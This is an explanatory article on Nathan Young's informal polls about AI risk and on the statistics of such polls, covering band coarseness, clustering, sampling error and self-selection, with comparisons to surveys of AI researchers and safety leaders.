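# Nathan Young's polls of views on AI risk

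## Nathan Young and how his polls work

Nathan Young is a forecaster and web developer who runs informal opinion polls, including some on the risks of artificial intelligence. He posts them on X (formerly Twitter), on viewpoints.xyz, a polling site he built, and on the EA Forum, the main online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Anyone who sees a poll can answer it. In his AI polls, he usually asks when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled humans) will arrive, whether developers should pause, how far to trust the AI labs, and what each voter's p(doom) is. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though people define it in different ways. Young's best-documented poll, which was about a conference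 rather than AI, drew detailed criticism of the way he asks questions.

Young's background is in forecasting. *ACX Grants Results*, a December 2021 list of awards on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, includes $5,000 for Young to write questions for Metaculus, a site where users put probabilities on future events, and to build links between forecasters and effective altruists. He was already a Metaculus moderator. According to *Nathan Young*, an entry in a third-party index of the blog's archive, Alexander later reported that Young had won much larger grants, mainly for a platform that generates forecasting questions, and had made the original project a lower priority. Young has also created many prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a probability. Some were about whether prominent people would commit crimes, and others were about whether scientific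 findings would replicate.

### Why he asks for numbers

Young's interest in polls fits his more general belief that "giving numbers is better than not giving them", as he wrote in *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies*. He thought carefully worked-out estimates were better still. He described himself as someone who makes up statistics and is open about it. In a discussion of how to compare charities, he suggested collecting everyone's estimates in one place, ranking the charities by their median estimates and letting readers point out results that look perverse. He thought that suspect work often comes before good work. Another user, ElliotTep, worried that readers would take such figures as more solid than they are.

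A forum user called Arepo likes forecasting, but feared that people would get used to bare figures, without knowing how the forecaster reached them or how confident the forecaster was. Arepo's ideal was a set of probability distributions that someone else could run through a simulation, changing the parts they disagreed with. According to another reply, made-up statistics tend to avoid extreme probabilities, because people hesitate to write down a very small number even when it is correct, and they draw attention to risks that are easy to define. Young found this kind of second-order worry over-clever and thought it could easily support the opposite conclusion.

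He may be right about forecasts, since a reader can at least ask the forecaster to explain. Arepo's objection is stronger against polls, because nobody can ask anonymous voters for their reasons.

### His own view of AI risk

The podcast Consistently Candid introduced Young as a "tentative AI optimist" with a p(doom) of 2–9% in *#8 Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation* (2024). By September 2025 he was less worried. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting* (2025), a post he said took about half an hour to write, he put the change, by feel, at "5% to like 1%". He still thought AI was probably a very serious issue that was worth focusing on and understanding, but he didn't necessarily favor pushing to slow it down in the next two years.

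The post lists considerations and marks each as raising the risk, lowering it or having an unclear effect. Young saw more risk because humanity may get only one attempt at building AGI, and because the United States may spend huge sums on AI if China looks likely to overtake it, though he thought China did not currently seem to want a race. He saw less risk because most past predictions of the end of the world rested on bad reasoning, the public is coming to dislike AI, and revenue is spreading across many companies, which makes it easier for governments to stop any one of them from deploying something disastrous. Young did not estimate how much each consideration changed the risk. A commenter on the EA Forum copy, *My AI vibes are shifting*, said it was not clear why they added up to a fall from 5% to 1%. This is close to Arepo's complaint, although here Young had published his reasons and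 left out only how he combined them. On LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, J Bostock asked what Young expected in the other 95–99% of cases, which a p(doom) figure does not describe.

Young has also had doubts about p(doom). In an earlier model of AI risk, he gave a 3% chance that AIs would kill or enslave humanity by 2050, after moving his estimate towards the median of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In the same piece, he called talking about p(doom) a poor practice and himself one of the worst offenders. He said it leaves people arguing over a made-up number when they could compare predictions for the next three years or so. His "like 1%" lacks the deadline and defined outcome of the 3% estimate, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that he changed his mind.

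In 2023 Young also gave $100 through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, to Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI (the most capable systems). In a comment that appears to explain the gift, he wrote that the campaign could give "some cover for slowing down". The AI companies were cooperating at the time, and he wanted some pushback available if they stopped.

Young doesn't hide any of this, and it is hard to place on one side of the AI debate. It still matters for his polls, because people choose whom to follow partly by whether they like that person's views, and followers are the people most likely to see a poll on X.

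### Three kinds of poll

**Single-choice polls.** A poll on X has a question with two to four answers, and each voter picks one. X's published rules allow up to 25 characters per answer, one vote per account and a running time of five minutes to seven days, with one day as the default. Voters see the tally as soon as they have voted, so someone who only wants to see the results has a reason to pick an answer. Neither the person who posted the poll nor other voters can see who voted or how.

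Each poll produces a total and a percentage for each answer. The results don't show how strongly people hold their opinions, why they hold them, or how the same person answered different questions. If Young asked about p(doom) on Monday and about a pause on Tuesday, he could not tell whether the people with a high p(doom) were the ones who wanted the pause.

Bands of probability lose something more. Take an invented poll that asks for p(doom) and offers four ranges:

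| Answer | Share of votes | Least it can add to the mean | Most it can add to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 20% | 0 points | 0.2 points |
| 1–10% | 35% | 0.35 points | 3.5 points |
| 10–50% | 30% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Over 50% | 15% | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Total | 100% | 10.85 points | 33.7 points |

The third column is calculated as if every voter were at the bottom of their band, and the fourth as if every voter were at the top. The mean p(doom) could therefore be anything from about 11% to about 34%. The median has a narrower range. It is somewhere between 1% and 10%, because the lowest band holds 20% of voters and the lowest two hold 55%. Someone reporting this poll could truthfully write either that most voters put the risk at 10% or less, or that nearly half put it at 10% or more.

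Young's own figures show how coarse such bands are. His 2024 range of 2–9% falls entirely within the second band, so he could have moved from 2% to 9% without changing his vote. His later figure of about 1% is on the boundary between two bands. The lowest band groups people who think the risk is one in 200 with people who think it is one in a million.

The EA Forum launched a built-in slider poll tool in April 2025. The voter sees a question or statement above a line, with an opposing view at each end, and picks a point on the line. The tool records that position, so it captures how much the voter agrees, which a single-choice poll does not. It doesn't record how sure the voter is, and unless the poll's author labels the line with numbers, two voters may mean different things by the same point. One forum user, polling others on how to trade speed against existential risk, translated a personal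 weighting of 99% to 1% as "hard agree", but someone with a weighting of 80% to 20% might have done the same.

Young had a version of this problem as a reader. He complained under one forum post that he could not see the specific numbers he was choosing without reading the chart. Toby Tremlett, who works on the Forum's debate weeks, replied that showing the numbers might be a feature for the third version of the polls.

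**Statement polls.** On viewpoints.xyz, voters agree with, disagree with or skip each of a series of short statements. Pol.is, an older site, works in much the same way. Both record each anonymous voter's answers as a row, so an analyst can see which opinions go together, but not how strongly voters hold them. Under *Is EA aligned a useful phrase*, an EA Forum write-up of a Pol.is poll, a commenter said they had to give the same "agree" to claims they strongly endorsed and claims they leaned towards only marginally. They suggested a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, or separate 100-point scales for agreement and confidence. Someone replied that the main bottleneck was that Pol.is was too hard to use and to get feedback from.

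### Sorting voters into groups

Because a statement poll keeps each voter's answers together, software can look for people who vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Pol.is, does this with a standard method called k-means clustering.

The software first turns answers into numbers, for instance 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for a skip. Suppose three invented voters answer three statements. Ana's row is (1, 1, −1), Ben's is (1, 1, 0) and Chloe's is (−1, −1, 1). Subtracting one row from another, squaring each difference and adding up the results measures how far apart two voters are. Ana and Ben are 1 apart, while Ana and Chloe are 12 apart, so Ana and Ben belong in the same group.

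With hundreds of voters the method needs a procedure:

1. Choose a number of groups, k, and place k starting points among the voters.
2. Assign each voter to the nearest point.
3. Move each point to the average position of the voters assigned to it.
4. Repeat the assigning and moving until nobody changes group.

The procedure is meant to minimise the total squared distance between voters and the centres of their groups, though it can produce a grouping that is not quite the best. An analyst then reads the statements that divide the groups and writes a description of each group.

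In the "EA aligned" poll, this produced four groups. The first called themselves effective altruists, cared about existential risk and did not worry about belonging. The second worried about not being insiders and found effective altruism a bit cultish, although they were often part of the movement's social life. The other two disliked the phrase "EA aligned" and differed in whether they worked in the movement's fields. A plain count would have shown only that most voters found the phrase fairly useful.

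The groups may not match real divisions in opinion, though. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, even if opinion is spread evenly, and The Computational Democracy Project itself says there is no one right way to find opinion groups. The groups also depend on which statements the poll includes, because k-means can't separate people over a disagreement that no statement covers.

### The Manifest poll

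That last weakness came up in 2024, when EA Forum users argued over the choice of speakers at Manifest, a conference for the forecasting community. Young offered to talk privately with people who disagreed with him, after which both sides would publish the statements they agreed on and the ones they didn't. A user named Jason asked how anyone would know that the participants represented the major groupings. Jason guessed that opinion varied along at least two major axes and would form at least four sizable clusters, probably five to seven.

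Young pointed to a poll he had already run on viewpoints.xyz. It had around 100 respondents. He had put the anonymous data up for download, so Jason could run a k-means analysis to look for clusters.

Jason replied that these were mostly not the right questions, which he blamed partly on timing. An early poll can miss the real points of dispute because nobody has found them yet, and a late one comes after much of the discussion is over. He also blamed the format, because short statements with two answers and an ambiguous "skip" make it easier to find two big camps than the smaller clusters inside them. Jason wanted five-point scales and follow-up questions. Respondents who thought the organisers had done wrong would be asked which considerations mattered most to that judgement and how much different facts would have changed it.

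Jason seems only partly right about format. Agree-or-disagree answers can separate more than two groups if there are enough well-chosen statements, as the four groups in the "EA aligned" poll suggest. The number of respondents was at least as limiting as the format. Splitting about 100 people into five to seven clusters would put an average of about 14 to 20 in each, too few to describe with much confidence. The timing problem is harder to overcome, since more respondents would not have supplied a missing question.

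Another user, Joseph, reacted to perhaps 50% or 60% of the questions with "it depends". He saw value in a quick and dirty poll, but thought its usefulness was noticeably limited, and that improving it would take much more careful drafting or costly interviews. Such reactions also affect the clustering. If the software counts a skip as zero, a voter who skips half the statements lands near the middle of the map, but k-means still assigns that voter to a camp. Statements about AI can prompt the same reaction. Someone who favours a worldwide pause but opposes one that binds a single country can't simply agree or disagree with "AI development should pause".

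Young answered that the poll was significantly better than no poll. He also found it exhausting to keep looking for better samples of the discussion with no sense that any would eventually convince people. Jason agreed that the poll was better than nothing and called Young's trade-offs reasonable, but said the data suited people asking different questions from Jason's.

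## Answers on catastrophe, timelines, a pause and the labs

No record of the results of Young's polls on AI is readily available. A percentage credited to one of them is hard to check or interpret without the question's wording and the number of votes.

Young's polls that do have a stated turnout are about effective altruism. Besides the Manifest poll, there is one on the movement's strategy, which had 89 responses when he shared it in June 2023 in *EA Strategy Fortnight Surfacing Poll (89 responses so far)*. Young invited readers to add statements or clarify existing ones, then followed up on some that had left voters unsure. One was that people who approve grants should not sit on the boards of the organisations they fund. Young had heard that sitting on those boards was normal among other funders, who want some control over their money. He also asked what people meant when they agreed,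 or weren't sure, that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had greatly affected outsiders' impressions of effective altruism. He seems to have used the poll mainly to find subjects worth discussing.

A reader asked how to see the number of voters, and Jason, who later criticised the Manifest poll, also wanted the full breakdown. Jason pointed out that if 30% agree with a statement, the other 70% may have disagreed or skipped it. If 30% of voters agreed that AI development should pause, they would be a clear minority if the other 70% disagreed, but would outnumber opponents three to one if 10% disagreed and 60% skipped.

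For figures on AI, the closest substitute is a set of EA Forum polls from 2025, which Young did not run. Denkenberger (2025) ran *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* to find out where effective altruists stood, because people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down were each placing them at the opposite extreme. Denkenberger also ran polls on doom and AGI timelines. Few people voted in these polls.

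### The chance of catastrophe

In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, Denkenberger asked voters for the mildest scenario they would call doom. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count a scenario in which people survive but AI takes control of their future (human disempowerment). The median probability was 15% each for a catastrophe with mass loss of life, disempowerment, and doom. The figure for catastrophe came from 12 answers.

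How doom is defined can change who looks more worried. Suppose Ella gives extinction a 10% chance and disempowerment without extinction another 5%. Finn gives them 2% and 30%. If doom means extinction, Ella's p(doom) is 10% and Finn's is 2%. If it includes disempowerment, Ella's is 15% and Finn's is 32%.

Differing definitions can also make people who agree appear to disagree. If every voter shared Finn's beliefs but 80% of them left disempowerment out of doom, as in Denkenberger's poll, that 80% would report a p(doom) of 2% and the rest would report 32%. The mean would be 8%, which no voter gave, and the results would seem to show a large optimistic camp and a small pessimistic one.

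The three equal medians are a little strange. Most of these voters understood doom as worse than disempowerment, and it would presumably involve mass loss of life. If so, a consistent voter can't think doom more likely than catastrophe, but can think the two equally likely if they expect almost any AI catastrophe to end in doom. Different people may also have answered the different questions, and we can't tell from the medians alone which explanation is right.

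Young's earlier 3% estimate covered enslavement by AIs as well as death. Most of Denkenberger's voters would not have called enslavement, a kind of disempowerment, doom, so the gap between his 3% and their 15% is a poor measure of how much more worried they were.

A commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom* found the question about the mildest scenario confusing and had a moral objection to another, which appears to have been about how much risk of doom people would accept in exchange for AGI. They thought it amounted to asking what share of the world's population a voter was willing to kill in expectation. They wrote that a million deaths and a billion deaths were both monstrous answers, although they would be rated very differently in the poll. With about 8 billion people alive, a million expected deaths corresponds to a one-in-8,000 chance of extinction, and a billion to a one-in-eight chance.

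This is a good argument against gambling with other people's lives without their consent, but a weaker one against asking the question. It is useful to know whether people would tolerate a risk of one in 8,000 or one in eight, even if both are wrong. The comparison with killing also leaves out any risk that AGI might reduce. Denkenberger had listed this for discussion, asking how large the yearly existential risk was from everything other than AGI.

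The poll's author learns of an objection like this only if someone writes it down. In *Nathan Young's Quick takes* (2019), a page of short posts that he has kept adding to, Young suggested two anonymous voting buttons for the forum, "I don't know" and "this is poorly framed". On a poll about doom, the second button would show whether others shared the commenter's objection.

### When AGI will arrive

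The median year for AGI in Denkenberger's timelines poll was 2035. Voters gave dates for the singularity, usually understood as the point when AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict or follow events. They also estimated when the world would become "crazy", which covered disruptive economic growth, unemployment, protests and misinformation. All three medians were in the mid to late 2030s.

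The median dates for AGI and the singularity were therefore at most about four years apart. If mostly the same people answered both questions, they expected little time between the arrival of AGI and a much larger upheaval. That would make preparation before AGI more important, and it might explain why some of them wanted to slow development beforehand. The "crazy" date is harder to interpret because protests and misinformation already exist, so each voter had to decide how much of them was enough to count as "crazy".

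A single year also doesn't show how uncertain a voter is. Someone who thinks AGI is most likely to arrive in 2030, but sees a good chance that it takes until the 2050s, could honestly answer 2030 or the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not, which might be 2037. These answers are also from 2025, and timelines go out of date faster than most opinions because each new advance in AI is a reason to revise them.

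### Whether to pause

Denkenberger's poll on the overall pace of AI had 39 votes and used a slider with 21 positions. The leftmost position was to accelerate artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far more capable than people) everywhere, with subsidies and no regulation. Other positions on the left were to speed up AGI or ASI in specific American labs, with separate options for safer and less safe labs.

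Denkenberger reported the results as rounded percentages. Only one set of whole votes fits them:

| Position | Share | Votes out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate | 5% | 2 |

The middle voter of the 39 wanted a pause only after some event or threshold. Counting from the top of the table, the first two rows contain 15 votes and the first three contain 23, so the 20th voter is in the third row.

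This result can be quoted accurately to give opposite impressions. A supporter of a pause could report that 59% wanted one, now or later, or wanted AGI never built. An opponent could report that 62% did not want to stop now. Both figures include the eight voters in the third row, whose position depends heavily on the trigger, because a pause after an AI system has killed many people is a very different policy from a pause once AI can do most AI research.

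Of the 39 people who voted, two wanted to accelerate AI, five wanted AGI never built, and the largest group wanted regulation without a pause. This counts against both of the caricatures that prompted the poll, at least for the people who voted. Denkenberger warned in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* of a large sample bias, so the exact shares may not hold for effective altruists in general.

Denkenberger acknowledged that people don't all agree on which positions on the scale are more extreme, and suggested that voters might have to average several positions to find their place. Someone drawn to positions 4 and 18 for different reasons would end up at 11, exactly in the middle, and would look like a moderate even though neither of their views is moderate.

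A voter's p(doom) doesn't determine their answer either. In the doom post, Denkenberger asked readers how much safer a pause of years or decades would make AGI, and how likely a temporary pause was to become permanent. Suppose two voters both put the risk of doom from AGI at 15% and the existential risk from other dangers at 0.1% a year, which would add up to about 2% over a 20-year pause.

- The first voter expects the pause to cut the risk from AGI to 10%. The chance of getting through both the pause and the arrival of AGI is 98% of 90%, or about 88%. Without a pause it is 85%, so the pause is worth having.
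- The second voter expects the pause to cut the risk only to 14%. The chance is then 98% of 86%, or about 84%, which is slightly worse than not pausing.

They disagree about what researchers and governments would achieve in 20 years, and neither a p(doom) poll nor a pause poll would show that. The sums also leave out the possibility of a permanent pause, which some people would welcome and others would see as losing everything AGI might make possible, including, as Denkenberger's questions suggest, settling the universe.

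### The labs

Denkenberger also asked what kinds of involvement with AI labs were acceptable, including working at one, investing in one and paying for its AI. The median respondent thought working on AI safety in a lab was acceptable.

This does not measure trust. Someone may want safety researchers to work at a lab because they think it is reckless, while someone else may believe everything the lab's leaders say about safety and still refuse to invest, because more money would speed up the race between companies. Measuring trust would require asking voters what they expect the lab to do, such as whether it would delay a profitable model that failed a safety test, or tell the public about a dangerous result.

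*Poll Results on AGI*, Niclas Kupper's LessWrong write-up of his Pol.is statement poll, reports that 75% agreed that corporate or academic labs were likely to build AGI before any government did, and 18% passed. At most about 7% disagreed, so roughly nine in ten of those who took a side agreed. Because the statement was a prediction, the result doesn't measure support for the labs, and some who agreed may have dreaded the outcome.

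Over a month, 74 people cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements. The average voter answered only about half of the statements, and the average statement received about 38 votes. Kupper allowed for this by considering both the percentage and the number of voters when identifying majority opinions. Because the passes were published, readers can separate people who disagreed from people who had no view, which addresses Jason's complaint about Young's strategy poll.

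### How the results enter arguments

People often ask for polls like these when someone claims to know what a whole community thinks. In an EA Forum thread by Holly Elmore, whose campaign for a moratorium Young had supported, a commenter wanted to see polls before accepting a claim about effective altruists' views on a pause. That seems reasonable, since even a rough count is better evidence of what most people in a movement believe than the impressions of whoever is arguing.

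Informal votes that Young set up apparently changed a decision about an earlier Manifest conference. In his quick takes, he recalled objecting to one of the main speakers planned for the event and holding some votes about it on the Discord server of Manifold, a prediction-market site. By his account, the median user agreed with him and the person did not speak. He had kept the dispute off Twitter because he thought that starting there would make it harder for anyone to back down. The votes worked partly because they were held among the people whose event it was. A poll on a pause has no such link to anyone who could order one, so it can only influence the debate.

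In June 2026 CaML, a research group, began a series of forum polls on disputes in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. CaML wrote in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* that many people it had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. It hoped to map the main disagreements and use the results to guide its own research.

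CaML avoided some of the problems in the earlier polls. For statements that something "will" happen, full agreement was meant to represent a probability of 100%, which gave the slider a definite meaning. The second round also included definitions. For example, a safety benchmark was "useless" if people should no longer treat its results as evidence of how models behave outside the test.

Even so, a user named MichaelDickens raised a familiar objection in the first round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*. One statement was that robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He called this the wrong question because he expected no current approach to work and thought the eventual solution would look like neither pretraining nor the training that follows it. Jasmine Brazilek replied that CaML had worded the statement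 so that people who thought a new paradigm was needed could disagree with it.

That gave MichaelDickens a way to vote, but it meant that people who think later training is enough and people who think the whole approach is hopeless would both disagree with the statement. A reader who saw most voters disagree could easily conclude that the community was confident in existing methods. CaML also planned to compare the forum's answers with those of a separate panel.

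## How far the answers represent the AI safety community

Informal polls like Young's are subject to chance error and self-selection, both of which can make the answers unrepresentative of the AI safety community. Chance error comes from who happens to vote, and it shrinks as more people do. Self-selection means that people with certain views are more likely to vote. It is probably the bigger problem, and extra votes don't reduce it.

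### Chance error

If a pollster drew 100 people at random from a large community and 60% favoured a pause, support in the whole community would probably be between 50% and 70%. The margin of error is usually calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number who voted. Here it comes to 0.096, or about 10 percentage points. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if the pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure.

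Denkenberger's forum poll on the pace of AI was smaller, and 26% of its 39 voters wanted a pause now. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points, giving a range of 12% to 40%. These voters weren't chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Self-selection

Suppose a pollster has 10,000 followers and 30% of them favour a pause. Supporters care more about the subject, so 4% of them answer, compared with 2% of the rest. The 3,000 supporters cast 120 votes and the other 7,000 followers cast 140, so the poll shows 46% in favour instead of 30%.

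More followers would not correct this. With 100,000 followers and the same response rates, 1,200 out of 2,600 voters would favour a pause, which is still 46%. The margin of sampling error would fall from about 6 percentage points to 2, so the wrong answer would look more reliable.

A poll's bias depends on how much more likely one side is to vote. If supporters are outnumbered 30 to 70 among the followers but vote at twice the rate, the poll shows them outnumbered only 60 to 70. We can apply the same calculation in reverse to Denkenberger's poll, where 59% wanted a pause now or later, or wanted AGI never built. The real share was about 42% if those people were twice as likely to vote as everyone else, and about 74% if they were half as likely. We can't tell from the votes alone how likely each group was to vote.

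Real gaps between groups can be much larger. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), the audience answered a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers.

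The paper lists other likely causes of the gap besides self-selection. The organisers added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question, and asked it more than two years later, after a lot of progress in AI. They also had the audience choose from bands, whereas the researchers could write any number. The bands can't explain much of the gap, because even if everyone in the middle band meant 40%, the audience's median would be eight times the researchers'. The other causes are harder to separate.

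### Who sees a poll

Young's followers on X are usually the first to see his polls, but reposts can change the mix of voters while a poll is running. If a campaigner for a pause reposted the invented poll above and brought in 200 more voters, 90% of them in favour, the result would rise from 46% to 65% without anyone changing their mind.

Votes on X are anonymous, but the EA Forum's slider polls can show how a person voted. In the comments on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Miles Tidmarsh of CaML told one user that their explanation was consistent with their "100% disagree answer". Some people will hesitate to take an unusual position under their own name. One forum user recalled feeling odd about giving 65% even in a survey they believed was anonymous, because they expected reputable effective altruists to say 10%.

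Neither site checks whether a voter belongs to the AI safety community, which has no membership list. A full-time alignment researcher and someone who follows Young for his prediction markets get one vote each.

### Surveys that choose whom to ask

A survey of a defined group at least makes clear whose opinions it is meant to measure. The largest such survey on AI risk, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), covers the wider field of AI research. It had responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 1,321 of whom answered the question that the Harvard organisers later adapted.

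About 20,000 researchers received invitations, and roughly 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had declined after reading the questions (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. The survey team found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but people who dislike questions about extinction may still tend to think extinction unlikely.

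The same survey shows how much wording can matter. Its combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but on the similar-sounding question of when all occupations would be fully automatable, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. Two polls on AGI timelines could therefore disagree widely even if they reached the same people.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed a narrower group. He contacted about 117 people who researched long-term AI topics, at places including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% overall, 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI.

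Even with a short, known list, the 73 people who didn't reply leave a lot of room for error. About 22 of the 44 who replied put the risk at 30% or more. The share of the full group who would say the same could be anywhere from 19%, if everyone who didn't reply put the risk lower, to 81%, if they all put it at 30% or more. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't narrow the range from the replies without an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

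Another survey from around the same time had 75 respondents and a median of 10%, although it also counted catastrophes from misuse, which should have pushed the figure up. Forum users discussed several explanations:

- MIRI staff were five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey, but only one of 43 in the other. This can't be the whole story, because Bensinger's median was still 26% without MIRI and those who gave no affiliation.
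- The other survey offered a fixed list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. That may have made low answers seem more normal.
- People who knew that Bensinger was worried about AI may have been keener to answer him, or may have given higher figures.

Two surveys of overlapping groups, both run by people who knew the field well, gave results that differed by a factor of three. A gap of that size between a poll on X and one on a forum therefore wouldn't show that their audiences disagreed.

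### AI safety leaders in 2026

The most recent figures for people close to the centre of the field come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for people working on existential risk. Attendees answered a survey in February, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and half gave figures between 14% and 50%. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving was 2033.

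| Group | Answers | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| Bensinger's group, 2021 | 44 | A drastically less valuable future because AI did not do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| The other survey of AI risk researchers | 75 | Existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse | 10% |
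| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The median for doom was 15% in Denkenberger's forum poll and 25% at the summit, but wording could account for the entire gap, so forum readers may have been no less worried than the leaders. The summit question covered every cause, not only AI, and it included disempowerment, which most of Denkenberger's voters didn't count as doom. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

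It can't explain the difference on timelines, where forum voters gave a median of 2035. The summit question defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, and some attendees wrote that this made their dates later. Attendees still gave an earlier year than forum voters. But the forum poll was older and small, and the two-year difference is well within the spread of the summit's answers, so I would call this agreement. Both groups disagree with the AI researchers of 2023, whose dates were more than a decade later.

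Critics in the forum comments questioned whether the attendees represented AI safety leaders. One guessed that the circle of people invited accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that attendees had read memos by prominent people before answering. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes had decided which memos were most prominent. Another critic listed groups with different outlooks, including supporters of a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and Anthropic staff, and doubted that averaging the answers of everyone at such a large event could show what the field's real leaders thought.

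A third commenter pointed out that selection affects timelines as well as risk. Someone who expects AGI in the 2080s has less reason to make a career of AI safety, so a survey of people who work in the field will tend to show short timelines. This applies even to a good sample of the community, because the effect comes from who joins. The result is misleading only if someone presents it as the view of AI experts in general.

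### A pause

The summit survey didn't ask directly about a pause. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That majority isn't directly comparable with the 59% in Denkenberger's poll, because "slowing" covers more than pausing. The options in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* included making progress very slow through heavy regulation, which a voter could choose without wanting a pause. Counting those voters would raise the forum's figure above 59%.

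The mix of researchers who answered also matters. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics studying AI sided with the public. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to favour fast development. Results on a pause could easily differ between a survey with more industry staff and one with more academics.

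A signed statement avoids some of the problems of an X poll because it is clear which group signed it and what text they supported. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures show the minimum number of supporters, but not the percentage of employees who agreed, because those who disagreed had nothing to sign. The signatories requested the means to slow down later, so their signatures should not be counted as votes for a pause now.

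### The same questions for researchers and readers

For its second round of polls in 2026, CaML put its questions to forum readers and to a panel of 15 alignment researchers, including Jeff Sebo of New York University and Scott Alexander. Giving both groups identically worded questions is a good way to find out whether forum readers differ from specialists. However, CaML chose the panel, and each member accounts for almost 7 percentage points of the panel's results, so only large differences between the groups would mean much.

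People can also interpret the same question differently. Dawn Drescher commented on the first round that people interested in decision theory usually mean something very sophisticated by "AI alignment", while others just mean an AI that acts roughly like a well-intentioned person. If the panel had more people interested in decision theory, it could appear to disagree with forum readers about AI when the two groups only defined the term differently. In the second round, one user said their answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. They wanted questions precise enough for a forecasting site, but accepted that fewer people would then answer.

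Interviews deal with this better because an interviewer can ask what someone means by alignment. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts to find out which views were consensus, contested or fringe, partly because many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. But 17 people are too few to estimate percentages, and each interview takes far longer than clicking an answer in a poll.

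### Inferring views from posts

Researchers can also study people's views without polling them, by analysing what they have already written. In November 2025, a researcher published an analysis of about 740 X accounts that discuss AI. They chose about 50 accounts by hand, then used data on who follows whom to find and rank others. They left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. An AI model then summarised each account's views from its recent posts, using about 400,000 posts in all.

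The summaries fell into five main groups. Some people thought that good institutions and technical safeguards could make AGI safe, while others expected superintelligence to kill everyone by default. People in the other three groups wanted to reach AGI by scaling up current methods, wanted AI to be open source, or doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Only two people voted for acceleration in Denkenberger's poll, so the study included people whom the forum barely reaches.

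Nobody had to volunteer for this study, which removes one kind of self-selection, but people still choose whether to post. A lab researcher who never tweets isn't included, and the 50 starting accounts influenced which others the search found. The AI model can also misread posts. In a companion analysis of Bluesky and Truth Social, it sometimes interpreted jokes or sarcasm as the opposite of what the writer meant. The study is much more useful for finding out which camps exist than for estimating how many people are in each.

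### Whether a quick poll beats guessing

Young defended his Manifest poll as significantly better than no poll, and insiders' poor guesses about a similar survey are some evidence for this. Two forum users who knew the field, one of whom kept a database of published risk estimates, predicted the results of Bensinger's survey, and both guessed too low. One of them expected a median of 10% on the first question, about the risk from too little technical safety research, but the actual median was 20%.

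Still, a poll can be worse than a guess. In the invented case above, a guess of 35% support for a pause would be closer to the truth than the poll's 46%. The poll would also be more persuasive, because it comes with a percentage and 260 votes.

I think Young is right when the question is whether a view exists. If someone says that no effective altruists want to pause AI now, ten votes for a pause in a forum poll are strong evidence against it, no matter who didn't vote. His case is weaker when the question is whether most effective altruists want a pause. Repeating a poll can help a little, since a constant bias will partly cancel out when comparing results over time. On X, though, one widely seen repost could change the audience enough to look like a shift in opinion.

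### Whether the community is right

A perfect survey would still show only what people believe, which even forecasting experts can confuse with what is likely to happen. LEAP, an AI forecasting panel, asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. LEAP's report originally presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and its publishers corrected it after a forum user objected.

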